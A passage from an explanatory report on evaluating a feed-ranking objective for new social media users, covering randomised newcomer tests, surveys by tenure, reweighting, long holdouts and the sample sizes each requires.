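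| Random groups of new users | Newcomers with the objective are no better off than newcomers without it, or more of them leave | Some newcomers get a worse feed for months | What happens after a full launch, when creators and the shared model adapt |
| Newly exposed users | They use the feed more, but it serves them worse by standards they set beforehand | Finding and paying people who still use an unranked feed | How people with no history or follows would react |
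| Surveys by time since joining | High-scoring posts satisfy long-standing users but not recent ones | More questions for new users | Whether people came to like the feed or the dissatisfied ones left |
| Reweighting to the expected population | The average benefit disappears with the expected mix of users | A wider margin of error | Anything about people unlike those in the test |
| Long holdout | The benefit fades or reverses over a year or more | Delay, and maintaining an old system | Which of many changes was responsible |

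Tests on held-out users usually check only the ranker's predictions. Bad predictions are a reason to fix the model before testing anything on real newcomers. If the logs include survey answers, the company can also test the objective by checking whether high-scoring posts got better answers. To imitate a newcomer, it should give the model only each held-out user's first few actions.

Comparing random groups of new users provides the most direct evidence, but the groups may need to be large. If 60% of newcomers say they are satisfied, a company needs about 1,500 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points. If only 2% of people respond, as on Kuaishou, it has to ask 75,000 newcomers in each group. It should also count everyone it assigned to a group, including those who left before it could ask them.

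Researchers can ask newly exposed users what they want before ranking has had much chance to influence their answers. Gauthier and colleagues compared people who switched to X's ranked feed with similar people who didn't, and a company could add to such a comparison by asking which posts each person would like to see more of. A rise in use would count in the objective's favour only if people were also seeing more of what they had asked for, or could give good reasons for having changed their minds.

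Surveys that compare users by how long ago they joined are easy to misread. Suppose 100 people join and 60 of them like the feed. If 25 of the other 40 leave within a year, 60 of the remaining 75 will like it. Satisfaction will have risen from 60% to 80%, although nobody has changed their mind. The company can avoid this mistake by surveying the same people several times and keeping the early answers of those who leave.

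To reweight the results, the company multiplies the effect on each group by that group's expected share of future users and adds the results. In the earlier example of heavy and light users, the average effect was a gain when heavy users made up 80% of the audience, zero when they made up one-third, and a loss when they made up 30%. The company can reweight only by differences it can observe, so it can't adjust for something like restlessness in Ma's model.

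A long holdout should begin when people sign up, as Facebook's did, and include new people every month. Companies are reluctant to wait for such results. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) notes that waiting even a few weeks for a full measure of long-term satisfaction slows a recommender system's learning. A long holdout may also need to be very large. In Ma's example, 15.7% of newcomers are still there after a year with the old ranker and 15.2% with the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a company would need to follow about 100,000 newcomers in each group.
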